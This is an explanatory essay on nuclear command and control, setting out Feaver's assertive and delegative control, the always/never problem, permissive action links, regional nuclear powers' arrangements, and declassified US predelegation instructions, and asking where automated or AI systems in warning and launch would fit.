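# Assertive and delegative nuclear command, and where automation falls between them

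## Nuclear command, civilian control and automation: the basics

Nuclear command and control is the set of arrangements by which a state decides whether to use its nuclear weapons, sends the order to the forces that hold them, and keeps anyone from using them without an order. Each nuclear state has to decide how far down the chain of command the power to use the weapons should extend. The American political scientist Peter Feaver distinguishes assertive control, in which political leaders keep central control of both the decision and the physical means to carry it out, from delegative control, in which military commanders lower down hold the weapons and judge when to fire them. Scholars drew both ideal types from the American experience of the Cold War.

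Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of people, procedures and equipment that connects warning to decision and decision to launch. Machines have had a part in it almost from the start. In *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, Cortino and Murphy (2026) describe how SAGE, an American air-defence system of the late 1950s, used one of the first computer networks to link the centres that directed fighters and anti-aircraft missiles. Artificial intelligence (AI) widens the range of tasks that machines can take over, which reopens the question of who holds control.

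### One order, from sensor to crew

Every nuclear power keeps its procedures secret, but the United States has released far more about them than any other, as the historian Wellerstein notes in *NC3 Decision Making* (2019). An American nuclear order is therefore the only one outsiders can follow through most of its steps. Suppose that another country fires long-range missiles at the United States.

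Satellites detect a missile launch first, using infrared sensors that register the heat of the rocket motors within minutes of liftoff. Ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain then track the missiles in mid-flight. A warning system merges the two streams of data, and officers at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian warning command, judge whether North America is under attack. As a safeguard, their assessment draws on two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). A fault that causes a false reading in one kind of sensor will probably not affect the other.

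The president then joins an emergency conference with the secretary of defence, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the most senior US officer) and other military leaders, who describe the attack and set out the options but only advise. According to a Congressional Research Service overview of launch authority, the president needs nobody's agreement to order a launch, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. General Mark Milley, when he was chairman, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain of command.

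The president then decides. A military aide stays nearby with a case, the "football", which reportedly holds a book of prepared war plans. The president can pick one of these or, if there is time, ask for an alternative from Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is in charge of the nuclear forces. To authenticate the order, the president reads out codes from a personal card, the "biscuit", which confirm the president's identity but don't test whether the order is sensible.

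STRATCOM's operations centre in Omaha, Nebraska, can then send the order to missile silos, bombers and submarines as an Emergency Action Message, a short coded instruction. Aircraft are ready to serve as command posts and relay messages to submarines if an attack destroys the centres on the ground. The crew that receives the message checks that it is valid and carries it out. According to the Congressional Research Service, military law requires the crew to obey a legal order from a competent authority, and senior officers who doubt an order's legality are more likely to consult the president and adjust the order than to refuse it.

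All this may have to happen very fast. A missile from Russian territory needs about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. After subtracting the time for detection, assessment and transmission, some analysts estimate that the president would have less than 10 minutes to understand the warning, review the options and choose. That limit applies only if the president wants to launch before the incoming warheads land. In *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, an overview for the Council on Foreign Relations, Dumbacher points out that current policy also allows the president to "ride out" the attack, because enough American forces would survive to strike back. A president who chose to use nuclear weapons first, which US policy permits, might face no such deadline. Still, much of the appeal of faster machines comes from the short time available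 to respond to an attack. General Anthony Cotton, a former head of STRATCOM, has said that the command will use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making".

### Always, never, and under civilian control

Any nuclear command system has to meet two competing demands. The weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, even after a surprise attack, and they must never go off otherwise, whether through accident, theft or a disobedient officer. Specialists call this the always/never problem. The Department of Defense includes both demands in its official statement of the command system's purpose.

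STRATCOM treats part of the "always" half as a measurable quantity, the probability that crews will receive a valid message and take every step needed to commit a weapon. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines the 2020 STRATCOM instruction that does this, which the Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained under freedom-of-information law. The "never" half is harder to measure because the events to be counted must not happen even once.

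On a narrow reading, neither demand protects against a leader who is wrong. A president who retaliates against a false alarm has given a valid order, and a crew that carries it out has done what "always" requires. Preventing this error depends on the quality of the information that reaches the president, which better locks and better discipline do not improve. Many of the proposed uses of AI are in preparing that information.

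Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, a chapter on nuclear and cyber weapons, add the demand that nuclear weapons should be under the highest level of civilian control, and call the result a trilemma. This control is far stricter than what governments require for conventional arms. On this view, whether to use a nuclear weapon is a political decision even in the middle of a war, while a general may decide where to send tanks.

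The first nuclear order gave a general some latitude over the day and the target. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) reconstructs it from declassified papers. In July 1945 an army directive told General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the US strategic air forces in the Pacific, to drop the first bomb on one of four named Japanese cities as soon after about 3 August as the weather allowed, and to drop more bombs as they became ready. The secretary of war and the army chief of staff approved the directive, but President Truman did not start the process that produced it. On 10 August, after the second bomb, Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his express permission. A National Security Council paper of 1948 made the president's sole authority written policy.

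Wellerstein explains that policy by the Truman administration's assumption that officers would be more willing than civilians to use the weapons in a war, so a civilian should act as a check on them. He thinks the assumption was probably right at least through the 1960s, when presidents several times resisted more aggressive military advice. He is less sure that it describes the US military now. He also notes that the argument supports civilian control but not specifically control by one person, since requiring two civilians to agree would satisfy it just as well. Blair, in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, values the American procedure because it takes the decision out of military hands, but wants major changes to restrain a president who would strike first without cause.

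Measures that help with one of the three demands tend to hurt another. Predelegation is permission given in advance to named commanders to use nuclear weapons if stated conditions arise. It helps with "always", because an enemy cannot block an order that the president has already given. But it weakens both "never" and civilian control because, as Feaver and Geers observe, a commander with this permission must also hold everything that a launch order needs, and could therefore issue an unauthorised order that looked genuine to everyone further down the chain of command.

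Storing warheads apart from their missiles makes accidental and unauthorised use much less likely, but it also slows the response, so an attacker may destroy the force before crews have assembled the weapons. Giles David Arceneaux and Feaver describe this trade-off in a chapter of Narang and Sagan's *The Fragile Balance of Terror* (2022), a collection on the newer nuclear powers.

Strict civilian control also carries a risk. If only the president can give the order, an enemy who kills the president or cuts communications may stop the order from going out. Strategists use the term decapitation for an attack aimed at the leaders who can order nuclear use rather than at the weapons. American law provides a line of succession through the vice president, the leaders of Congress and the cabinet, but Feaver and Geers doubt that more than a handful of these people would be ready to manage a nuclear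 war, and one attack might kill many of them. Airborne command posts and predelegation are two responses to this danger.

A permissive action link, or PAL, strengthens both "never" and civilian control. It is a lock that prevents a weapon from being armed until someone enters a code, which a higher authority keeps elsewhere. Soldiers can guard, move and maintain the weapon without being able to use it. Feaver and Geers say that such devices separate possession from usability. The United States has fitted them since the 1960s. Wellerstein notes that commanders at times resisted codes and locks of this kind because they feared these would make the threat of retaliation less believable. A PAL can weaken that threat because the weapon stays locked if the people who hold the code die before they can send it.

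### Could, may, and must judge

Permissive action links (PALs) work because the authority to use a nuclear weapon can be separated from the ability to use it. Authority is the recognised right to order nuclear use, and ability is the physical and technical power to carry it out, with or without that right.

On a normal patrol, the crew of a British missile submarine is able to launch its missiles but not authorized to. Arceneaux and Feaver, in the volume edited by Narang and Sagan, report that the Royal Navy has complete physical control of the missiles on patrol and that no technical lock prevents their use. A safe on board holds a letter in which the prime minister tells the commander what to do if contact with the political leadership is lost.

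Suppose the letter said to retaliate if Britain had been destroyed. Once contact failed, the commander would have the authority to fire as well as the ability, but would have to make a difficult judgement about whether radio silence meant that Britain was gone. Discretion is the judgement that an instruction leaves to the person carrying it out. An order to fire a named missile at a named target at a stated minute leaves almost none, whereas Spaatz had a good deal in 1945.

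A computer that replaces the commander has the ability to launch if someone connects it to a launcher. Governments could give it something like authority by writing a rule that treats its output as an order. Whether it has discretion is harder to say, because a computer that checks whether Britain has been destroyed is applying a test that somebody set.

### Two kinds of automation and four jobs

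How visible that test is depends on the system's design. In fixed-rule automation, programmers write out the instructions. For example, a warning program might report an attack whenever a satellite and a radar each detect at least five missiles. An officer can find that threshold in the code, ask who chose it, and have it changed.

Machine learning works without a written rule. Engineers give the system many examples, such as recordings and simulations of missile launches and of harmless events, and the system adjusts its many internal numbers, called parameters, until it sorts the examples well. It then applies those parameters to new data. Lin argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that this is still a way of programming a computer, and that it is statistical throughout. A person can in principle trace a conventional program from input to output, but nobody can in general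 turn the parameters of an advanced learned system into rules that a human understands. The imagined warning system would no longer have a written rule with a five in it. People would still choose the examples and the level of confidence at which the alarm sounds, but none of them could say exactly which pattern would set it off.

Nuclear warning poses an added problem because nobody has recordings of a large nuclear attack. Dumbacher calls creating good training data for an early-warning model a notable challenge.

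A machine's role in the chain matters as much as how it works. Sensing systems gather and combine signals and report what seems to be happening. Lin cites a false alarm from November 1979, when someone loaded a training tape into a live US warning computer. He argues that an AI assigned to combine all the sensor data would almost certainly have taken the tape for a real attack, because a realistic exercise supplies the same data as a real attack. Spotting the mistake required looking at something other than the sensors. Lin's AI is hypothetical, and a designer could give such a machine other evidence to consult, but someone would have to think of that beforehand.

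Other systems advise a person, who then chooses. They might rank the possible responses, draft a plan, or estimate what each option would destroy. Dumbacher expects AI to enter American nuclear systems mainly in advisory roles and in warning, through planning tools and the merging of intelligence. Still other systems transmit a decision that somebody has already made. Cortino and Murphy describe an American example from 1961, a missile that would broadcast launch codes in flight if leaders could not send the order any other way.

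A system that triggers starts the launch itself when its conditions are met, without further human action. Lin knows of no serious proposal to give a computer the decision to launch, and official US policy keeps a human "in the loop". The historical system closest to this type is the Soviet one that Western writers call "Dead Hand", which Feaver and Geers cite for its automaticity.

Feaver's distinction involves two groups of people, political leaders and military commanders. When a machine does part of what either group used to do, the distinction could apply in three ways. Automation may delegate authority to the machine, which takes the place of the trusted general. It may instead delegate authority to the officers, officials, engineers and contractors who configure the machine, choosing its rules, thresholds, data, default settings and menu of options long before a crisis. Or it may delegate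 no authority and give central leaders a new instrument of control, as the PAL did, by applying their instructions where they once had to rely on an officer's obedience.

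## Assertive and delegative control: what the distinction says

In *Guarding the Guardians*, a book on civilian control of the American arsenal, Feaver (1992) based the distinction on who decides on nuclear use and who has custody of the weapons. Assertive control keeps the decision and the weapons at the political centre, while delegative control gives both to commanders lower down. An article from the same period, *Command and Control in Emerging Nuclear Nations*, applied the distinction to states with newer and smaller arsenals.

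South Africa, which built six bombs in the 1980s and then gave them up, had a highly assertive system. Before anyone could use a bomb, the president had to send simultaneous orders to the ministers of defence and energy affairs. The ministers passed authentication codes down parallel chains to people from the armed forces, the atomic energy corporation and the arms corporation. Each bomb lay in two halves in separate vaults, away from the aircraft, and a mechanical lock blocked the nuclear reaction until someone removed it.

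By contrast, the Royal Air Force of the 1950s and 1960s had custody of both the fissile cores and the casings of its bombs, which had no electronic locks. The chief of the air staff had the means to send the bombers to their targets, or to a holding area to await orders, without any civilian taking part. Arceneaux and Feaver describe both systems in the volume edited by Narang and Sagan.

Assertive control favours the "never" half of the always/never problem. Its weakness is that killing the leaders can prevent retaliation. An attack that killed South Africa's president and the two ministers, for example, would probably have left the bombs in their vaults. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, says such a force fails "safe or impotent", depending on how one feels about it.

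Delegative control favours "always", and it fails when a weapon that no political leader wanted to use goes off by accident or is fired without authorisation. Arceneaux, in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, points out that a rogue officer may bypass the chain of command on purpose, but a loyal officer whose position is about to fall may also fire without asking, to stop the enemy from overrunning the unit or capturing its weapons. Since a purely delegative system has few locks, it relies almost entirely on the professionalism of the people who hold the weapons.

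### Why states lean one way or the other

Feaver's original explanation had a strategic part and a domestic part. The strategic part was that a state that fears losing its weapons or leaders to a first strike has reason to delegate, so that somebody can still fire back. Feaver called this pressure time-urgency, the degree to which a state believes its arsenal must be ready for rapid use. It is strongest for a state with a small arsenal, little territory and a nuclear-armed enemy.

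The domestic part concerned relations between civilians and the military. Feaver expected firm civilian control of the armed forces to lead to more delegation, because a government that is sure its officers will obey risks little by letting them hold the weapons. A government that fears a coup has strong reason to keep the weapons away from the military.

Arceneaux (2015), in *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations*, tested both parts of the theory on India and Pakistan and found problems with both. The strategic pressures either did not differ between the two countries or predicted their systems only weakly. On the domestic side, the countries did the opposite of what the theory predicted. India's civilians dominate its military and have kept nuclear control to themselves, whereas Pakistan's army, which intervenes in politics, has obtained procedures that let it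 respond faster. Two neighbouring rivals are a small sample, but the result raised doubts about a theory that scholars had used for more than twenty years and barely tested.

By 2022 Arceneaux and Feaver had reversed the domestic prediction. They expect officers with more political influence to get more delegative systems, because armed forces tend to prefer offensive plans and freedom from interference, and custody of the weapons helps with both. They also expect leaders who fear coups, rebellions or mass protests to centralise control of the weapons. Leaders' trust in their officers is therefore distinct from the officers' influence over them, and in Pakistan the two favour opposite arrangements.

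Neither factor accounts for all eight countries in their survey, which covers every nuclear power except the United States and Russia. Israel and South Africa combined influential armed forces with assertive control. A coup attempt in France directly affected its nuclear arsenal, but French control did not become much more assertive as a result.

Nuclear threats explain even less. China and India have both faced nuclear-armed enemies and kept assertive control, the opposite of what time-urgency predicts. The danger of losing a conventional war is a better explanation. Cold War France, Pakistan and North Korea all faced it, and all three arranged for commanders to hold usable weapons in peacetime or to receive them early in a crisis. The logic is that a weaker army can deter an invasion if the invader expects early nuclear use, and early use is easier to believe when a front-line commander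 can fire.

Some arrangements persist mainly because they already exist. Before Britain had any nuclear weapons, a military-led body called the Herod Committee devised plans to put all the weapons' components in RAF custody. The armed services later successfully resisted technical controls such as permissive action links. The arrangement outlasted the Soviet threat that might have justified it. Arceneaux and Feaver attribute this partly to bureaucratic inertia.

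Narang had objected that earlier explanations didn't specify which factor prevails when several conflict. Arceneaux answers this objection by asking three questions in order. He first asks whether the state has a nearby enemy with a much stronger conventional army, and then whether the regime faces serious threats at home. A state with only the foreign threat delegates in peacetime, while one with only the domestic threat centralises. A state with both centralises in peacetime and hands the weapons over early in a crisis. The third question, how much autonomy the armed forces have, determines the outcome only when neither threat is present.

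This is a clear improvement on a list of competing causes, because it makes a definite prediction for each state. But only eight of these regional nuclear powers have ever existed, most of them very secretive, and a scheme with three variables could fit eight cases fairly well even if it were false.

### When, rather than whether

Narang had used Feaver's two categories in his earlier book on the smaller nuclear powers, but he came to think the categories had held back the study of those countries. Military personnel, not political leaders, operate the missile launchers and bombers, so every state must at some point give them the ability to use its nuclear weapons, however it handles the authority to do so. For Narang, the question is when a state gives them that ability. *Beyond the Rubicon*, Arceneaux's (2019) doctoral dissertation, had made the same argument a month earlier, and Narang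 was on the dissertation committee.

Narang argues that a state might delegate in peacetime, early in a conflict, midway through it, or very late. Some states delegate in peacetime because they are confident in their crews and procedures, as he thinks the United States was during the Cold War. A state might also do so because it fears its communications would not survive the first shot. He doubts that any country was in that position in 2019, but suggests that Pakistan may have been in it briefly after its first tests in 1998, when it had no dedicated nuclear command system and was soon fighting India.

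Delegation in the middle of a war suits a state that would use its nuclear weapons mainly to get outside help. South Africa planned that, if it were losing a war, it would reveal its arsenal to the United States and, if that brought no help, set off one bomb as a demonstration, possibly from a single Buccaneer aircraft. Israel's defence minister, Moshe Dayan, reportedly ordered a visible check of the country's nuclear forces during the 1973 war so that Washington would notice. Very few soldiers need to cooperate to send such signals, and Narang thinks it unlikely that Israel delegated anything.

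Arceneaux and Feaver reduced the four moments to three types. They kept Feaver's terms, assertive and delegative, and added conditional control between them. They count Israel and South Africa as assertive. The table follows Arceneaux's account of the three types.

| | Delegative | Conditional | Assertive |
|---|---|---|---|
| When commanders gain the ability | In peacetime | Early in a crisis | Late in a crisis |
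| State of the weapons in peacetime | Assembled, with the forces | In parts, kept close to one another | In parts, spread over distant sites |
| Technical locks | Few or none | Present, but crews can bypass them | Extensive |
| Main danger | Accident or unauthorised use | Unintended escalation | Decapitation |

The new type matters because it has dangers that a choice between two fixed systems would hide. A state that fits warheads to its missiles in the first days of a crisis may only want to protect them, but an enemy watching by satellite could easily think the state is preparing to attack, and so strike first. Officers also gain a large say in nuclear operations just when political leaders may be trying to calm the crisis. All this happens while both sides are badly informed and under stress.

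The claim that every state delegates is rather weak for states that hand over the ability to fire late. Narang thinks China would probably give its missile units that ability only together with the order to fire. The crews could then do only what their leaders had just ordered, which leaves them so little discretion that it hardly counts as delegation.

The claim also depends on leaders needing soldiers to deliver the weapon. A machine that carried an order straight from the leader to the missile would remove that need, and with it the reason every state must eventually delegate.

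### Submarines, battlefield missiles and stored warheads

Missile submarines are the clearest case of peacetime delegation. According to Narang, an American crew during the Cold War could have used its missiles even if it had lost contact with the national leadership. He wrote in 2019 that British crews can do the same. A missile submarine's purpose is to survive an attack that may have killed everyone entitled to give it orders, and its crew could not retaliate after such an attack if they needed a code from those leaders.

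Still, Britain does not obviously need the arrangement. Its missiles have no assigned targets in peacetime, and Arceneaux and Feaver note that its posture could allow days before a launch. A country with that much time could keep a code ashore and send it when needed, as long as it trusted its communications to survive. Yet the crew has all the targeting information on board. The British system delegates the ability to launch much more than the authority to launch, which depends on the prime minister's letter.

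The standard example of conditional control is Pakistan's Nasr, a battlefield nuclear missile for use against advancing Indian troops. In peacetime Pakistan stores its fissile cores apart from the detonators and its warheads apart from the missiles. Narang expects that if India mobilised its army across the border, Pakistan would assemble at least some weapons and prepare the Nasr batteries to move up behind the front. Pakistan's version of the permissive action link is probably a simple code lock, and the forces that hold the weapons probably include technical teams able to bypass it.

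From then on each battery commander may be able to fire. Feroz Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier, has suggested that at least this part of the force has to "fail deadly", meaning it must remain usable when contact with the leadership breaks down. Narang concludes that Pakistan might end up with ten thresholds for nuclear use, one for each brigadier with a battery, who would have to judge whether the Indian advance threatens the country's existence. He allows that Pakistan might keep the batteries in secure storage until much later in the war. He also notes that the danger has some deterrent value, because an invader cannot be sure that anyone in Islamabad can stop a launch.

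China was at the opposite end when Narang wrote. It kept its warheads in a central depot and a few regional sites, away from the missiles. Every step towards readiness needed approval from the chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. At the storage sites, a political commissar released warheads to the missile units only on instructions from the country's top leaders. The units reportedly practised fitting the warheads and launching the missiles in a simulated aftermath of a nuclear attack. These arrangements suited China because it had promised never to use nuclear weapons first and was prepared to absorb a strike before answering.

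Two developments were already casting doubt on that description. The first was China's newer missile submarines. They presumably leave port with their warheads fitted, which is hard to reconcile with separate storage unless China keeps them in port until late in a conflict. The second was China's interest in more silos. Christopher Clary, in his chapter of Narang and Sagan's book, cites a 2020 US Defense Department assessment that treated this interest as a sign that China might move to launch on warning, that is, to firing before the incoming warheads arrive.

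A state that means to do this has to keep its warheads fitted to its missiles in peacetime, not stored in a depot. For China, that would remove one of the physical barriers that made it the model of assertive control. Even if the chairman alone could still give the order, the missile units would be much closer to being able to fire. Whether this made China's system delegative would depend largely on its technical locks, about which outsiders know little. The accounts of all these countries date from 2019 to 2022, and the Chinese one is the most likely to be out of date.

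India has moved a little in the same direction. It was strongly assertive for decades, with a civilian department holding the fissile material, but it now keeps more missiles in sealed canisters with their warheads already attached. Narang adds that a single country can have several systems of control at once. India might keep its land-based missiles under central control throughout a war but give a submarine crew usable weapons as soon as the submarine sails.

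### Central or dispersed, civilian or military

Assertive control and civilian control are distinct, although the United States adopted them together when its 1948 policy gave the decision to use nuclear weapons to a central, civilian authority. Arceneaux observes in a footnote that Feaver's terms usually assume that civilians assert or delegate control, but that for most of Pakistan's nuclear history the people doing so were not civilians.

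On paper, Pakistan's prime minister chairs the National Command Authority, which sets nuclear policy. Arceneaux and Feaver write that in practice the military-led Strategic Plans Division holds authority over nuclear use. Narang and Sagan call the regime "de facto praetorian", meaning that the army dominates politics. In peacetime, Pakistan therefore has central control without much civilian control.

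Arceneaux counts this as assertive because he defines the term by political leadership "whether civilian or military". His definition works well enough for questions about accidents and decapitation, since a locked vault is just as safe, and just as slow to open, when a general has the key. But it leaves out the Truman administration's reason for central control, which was to have civilians act as a check on military officers. And when Pakistan hands a battery to a brigadier in a crisis, control passes from senior soldiers to junior ones rather than from politicians to soldiers.

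The distinction between civilian and military control is of little help in North Korea's case, because Kim Jong Un is both leader of the ruling party and supreme commander of the army. A 2013 law allows nuclear weapons to be used only on the supreme commander's final order. A party committee looks after the warheads in peacetime, and the rocket force reports directly to Kim, which makes sense for a ruler who has to worry about rivals inside his own regime.

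North Korea's system is highly centralized, but it may not stay so for long in a crisis. An American attack might cut Kim's communications within hours, so Narang, like Arceneaux and Feaver, expects him to move early to give others the ability to fire. Narang mentions a "dead hand" as an alternative, and automation may appeal to autocrats partly because it would let them avoid delegating. The evidence for all of this is scarce, and much of it comes from the regime's own statements.

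Even when a civilian firmly holds the central authority to give the order, soldiers' judgement may influence the decision. CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* makes this point about American presidents, who may defer to military expertise.

The two axes make four combinations, and three of them have clear examples. India is central and civilian, Pakistan in peacetime is central and military, and a British submarine on patrol is dispersed and military. Examples of the fourth, control by civilians outside the political leadership, are harder to find. The nearest are the civilian agencies in Israel and India that held the fissile cores while the armed forces operated the missiles and aircraft, so the agencies could withhold a weapon but not fire one. Engineers and contractors who configure an automated system would also belong in this fourth group, but Feaver's two types, which distinguish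 political leaders from military commanders, have no obvious place for them.

### Five questions for any arrangement

"Assertive" and "delegative" therefore combine several facts that can vary separately. The five questions below all draw on these authors' work, although no author lists them together. Each can be asked about a machine as well as an officer.

1. Who has the authority to order nuclear use?
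2. Who has the ability to carry it out?
3. Who judges whether the conditions for use are met?
4. When does control pass from the centre to whoever will fire?
5. Can the centre take it back?

Authority and ability should be considered separately because the usual classifications are based on ability. Arceneaux chooses ability because accidents and unauthorised launches depend on what people can do rather than on what they are allowed to do. That is reasonable, but it can hide disagreement about who has authority. Narang thinks that a Pakistani battery in the field would still nominally need an order from the national leadership, while Arceneaux and Feaver think that field commanders could authorise use themselves. Both accounts put Pakistan among the early delegators, but a brigadier who fires without an order is disobeying in Narang's account and may be following instructions in Arceneaux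 and Feaver's.

The person who judges when to fire can be different from the person who holds the authority and the weapons. Suppose a government tells one commander to fire if enemy troops cross a certain river, and another to fire if the state is about to fall. Both have the same authority and the same weapons, but the first only has to observe a fact that others could check, while the second has to interpret the whole war after seeing only part of it. Most of the discretion in a nuclear command system comes from how such conditions are worded.

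The question of timing comes from Narang and Arceneaux. The revised typology addresses only indirectly whether the centre can take control back. Under conditional control, weapons go out to the forces early in a crisis, and most crises end without a war, so somebody also has to bring the weapons back. Leaders who still have working communications can order the batteries to return to storage, but they can't remotely disable a battery whose crew has already bypassed the lock. If communications fail, as Narang fears they might in Pakistan or North Korea, the centre may have no control left. With a lock that needed a new code every day, the ability to fire would lapse unless the centre renewed it.

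A leader who fears decapitation might switch on a computer that will launch missiles if it loses contact with the capital and detects nuclear explosions. The authority to launch is the leader's, at least at first. The computer has the ability to launch from the moment the leader switches it on, which could be years before a war or an hour into one. The leader can take back control while the off switch is within reach, but an attack on the capital would put it out of reach. People and the computer share the judgment, because people decide beforehand how many explosions are enough and the computer counts them.

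## Predelegation: permission given to officers in advance

Predelegation is the closest that a purely human command system comes to automation, because a president sets the conditions in advance and an officer, rather than a computer, later judges whether they have been met. The United States has declassified enough of its Cold War instructions to show who received this permission, what it covered, and how badly outdated one version became.

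### What Eisenhower allowed

President Dwight Eisenhower first gave advance permission in the mid-1950s, allowing the use of nuclear weapons to defend American territory against air attack. On 22 May 1957 he signed a wider authorisation. Officials took until late 1959 to turn it into instructions that commanders could follow, and they were still revising the text in May 1960. The National Security Archive, a Washington research group that first asked for the papers in 1993, published most of the text in its collection *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (2001).

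President Eisenhower's instructions allowed the armed forces to use nuclear weapons "when the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit a specific decision" by the president or a successor. The listed circumstances included a nuclear attack on the United States, missiles fired at it from a submarine, an air or missile attack on a major American force, and a major assault by Soviet or Chinese forces on an area abroad where major American forces were stationed. Eisenhower wanted to rule out a nuclear reply to a border skirmish. The permission lapsed as soon as a commander could talk to the president again.

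In most cases, officers with advance permission could use nuclear weapons even if the enemy had not. If Soviet-bloc armies had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the American commander in Europe could have responded with nuclear weapons on his own judgement. Eisenhower had reservations but accepted this because NATO planned to use nuclear weapons early in a large European war anyway.

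The permission went to the heads of Strategic Air Command, European Command and Atlantic Command, among others. Feaver and Geers put the number at up to seven, all of three- or four-star rank, from Eisenhower's presidency to Gerald Ford's. At a meeting in June 1958, Eisenhower insisted only six or seven officers should read the instructions, and each should certify that he had shown them to nobody else. He thought giving the authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". In another record at the National Security Archive, he objects to any commander passing the authority down, for example to the general commanding the Seventh Army in Europe, without specific presidential approval.

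Eisenhower himself tightened the wording of the instructions so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". Because he did not think good wording was enough, he asked Thomas Gates, the deputy secretary of defence, in November 1959 to meet the commanders so that they would all be of "one mind" about the letter and the spirit of the instructions. Officials can word a computer's instructions just as carefully, but they have no way to explain the intent behind them to the computer.

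He had some reason to worry about how officers would read their orders. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, who had long led Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. The declassified list does not cover bombers still on Soviet airfields.

### Four emergencies, and a plan that went out of date

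President Kennedy left the instructions in force. In March 1964 President Johnson approved an updated version, code-named "Furtherance", which he understood to be "basically the same". That September his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, summarised it as covering four emergencies in *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*.

| Emergency | Must the commander try to reach the president? | Permitted target |
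|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the US through air or space | Not if the delay would let the attack through | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Imminent missile attack on the US from the sea | Not if the delay would let the attack through | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Retaliation for a nuclear attack on the US | Yes, with every effort | The Soviet Union |
| Major assault on major US forces at sea or abroad | Yes, with every effort that does not endanger the command | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

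Officers therefore had the most freedom where their weapons would kill the fewest civilians. Bundy traced this to Eisenhower's belief that using a nuclear weapon only against military forces was a much less serious decision.

Barry Goldwater, Johnson's opponent in that year's election campaign, raised the subject of predelegation, and Johnson replied in a speech in Seattle that he alone controlled the use of nuclear weapons. Bundy told him privately that this was inaccurate and advised him to admit that instructions existed for some very specialised contingencies.

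The instructions for the third emergency had a flaw that Bundy's summary leaves out. They called for retaliation against the "Sino-Soviet" bloc, and General Andrew Goodpaster, director of the Joint Staff, explained in March 1964 that this meant every Soviet and Chinese ally except Yugoslavia. Moscow and Beijing had fallen out by then. The main American war plan already allowed for this by letting leaders withhold strikes on China or on some countries in eastern Europe (National Security Archive, 2018). After a purely Soviet attack, a living president could therefore have spared China, but a commander acting for a dead president had instructions to strike both countries.

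The mismatch lasted until the autumn of 1968. According to a record held by the National Security Archive, the secretary of defence, Clark Clifford, recommended three changes at a White House meeting on 14 October. Commanders would respond against the Soviet Union or China rather than both, and could keep the response limited, because the attack might be small or accidental. They would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons, and they would receive two documents instead of one. Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy, called the change essential and said of the old orders, "This was dangerous." The Joint Chiefs agreed, and Johnson approved the new instructions the next day.

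According to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (2012), the second document was a list of American nuclear agreements with foreign governments. The new papers also specified who would inherit a commander's "personal authority" if he too was unavailable, at least for the four commands with the largest nuclear responsibilities. The permission could therefore pass further down the chain of command than the handful of officers Eisenhower had in mind.

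No available document explains why the correction took so long, but secrecy probably played a part. Very few people could read the instructions, so few could notice that they no longer matched the war plan or the state of the communist world. A rule in a secret computer program could become outdated for the same reason.

Much less is known about later policy. The released papers don't show whether President Nixon kept the 1968 instructions. The government reportedly planned in 1976 to revoke some or all of the permissions, yet war planners were still debating predelegation in the 1980s as an answer to decapitation. When the first documents came out in 1998, the White House declined to comment, but unnamed sources told the Los Angeles Times (*Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*) that some elements of predelegation still existed. In 2001, the Defense Department apparently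 resisted full release of Eisenhower's instructions because parts of them related to war plans then in effect. This may suggest that predelegation continued, but it has other possible explanations. In 2017, Feaver and Geers could find no public answer to whether any predelegation remained.

### The case for it and the case against

Feaver and Geers defend predelegation mainly by comparing it with other ways to survive decapitation. The government could build communications that would withstand any attack, but this would be prohibitively expensive and might not be technically possible. It could rely on the legal line of succession, which they expect to move too slowly in a nuclear war. Or it could let command pass down the military hierarchy once the president was gone, from the secretary of defence to the next most senior officer and so on. They doubt that civilians would accept this or that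 the Supreme Court would allow it. It might also produce "multiple presidents" as officials repeatedly lost and regained contact.

Predelegation avoids these problems and costs almost nothing. It also has the strongest legal basis, because the officer carries out an order that the president gave while alive and in office. Legal authority stays with an elected civilian, and the officer has only a conditional power to act on it. The president can make the conditions as narrow as he likes and can retake control when communications return.

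A president who predelegates with careful instructions sets the rule for using nuclear weapons, but a general decides whether a particular attack calls for them. Whether the president has kept civilian control depends on whether control means setting the rule or making that decision. A computer that followed a president's rule would raise the same question, though no general would be involved.

The other two advantages are weaker in practice. Narrow conditions protect against a reckless officer, but the president has to write them for a war that nobody can picture in detail. Feaver and Geers conclude that instructions need some flexibility to work, but that nobody wants much room for interpretation with nuclear weapons. The "Furtherance" orders were flawed because they left commanders to judge whether the president was out of reach but fixed the enemy and the scale of the response years ahead.

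Johnson could easily revoke or change the orders in peacetime. During a war, a president who regained contact might have to take authority back from an officer in the middle of a fast-moving crisis, and it may be impossible to recall weapons already launched.

The main danger of predelegation is a commander who issues an unauthorised order that looks valid. Locks can't guard against this without defeating the purpose of predelegation, so safety depends on the officer's integrity. Feaver and Geers accept that the armed forces invest heavily in that integrity, but they don't think the remaining risk is trivial. Even an honest officer may judge differently from a politician. He may want to fire to save his forces, perhaps over an ally's territory, when a politician might accept their loss to keep the war from spreading.

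These arguments are weaker for defensive weapons, such as nuclear-armed anti-aircraft missiles. Such weapons are useful for only a few minutes, so waiting for permission does more harm, and most would explode over the United States or Canada rather than on enemy soil. This reasoning fits Bundy's first two emergencies but not his other two, which show that American predelegation went well beyond defence.

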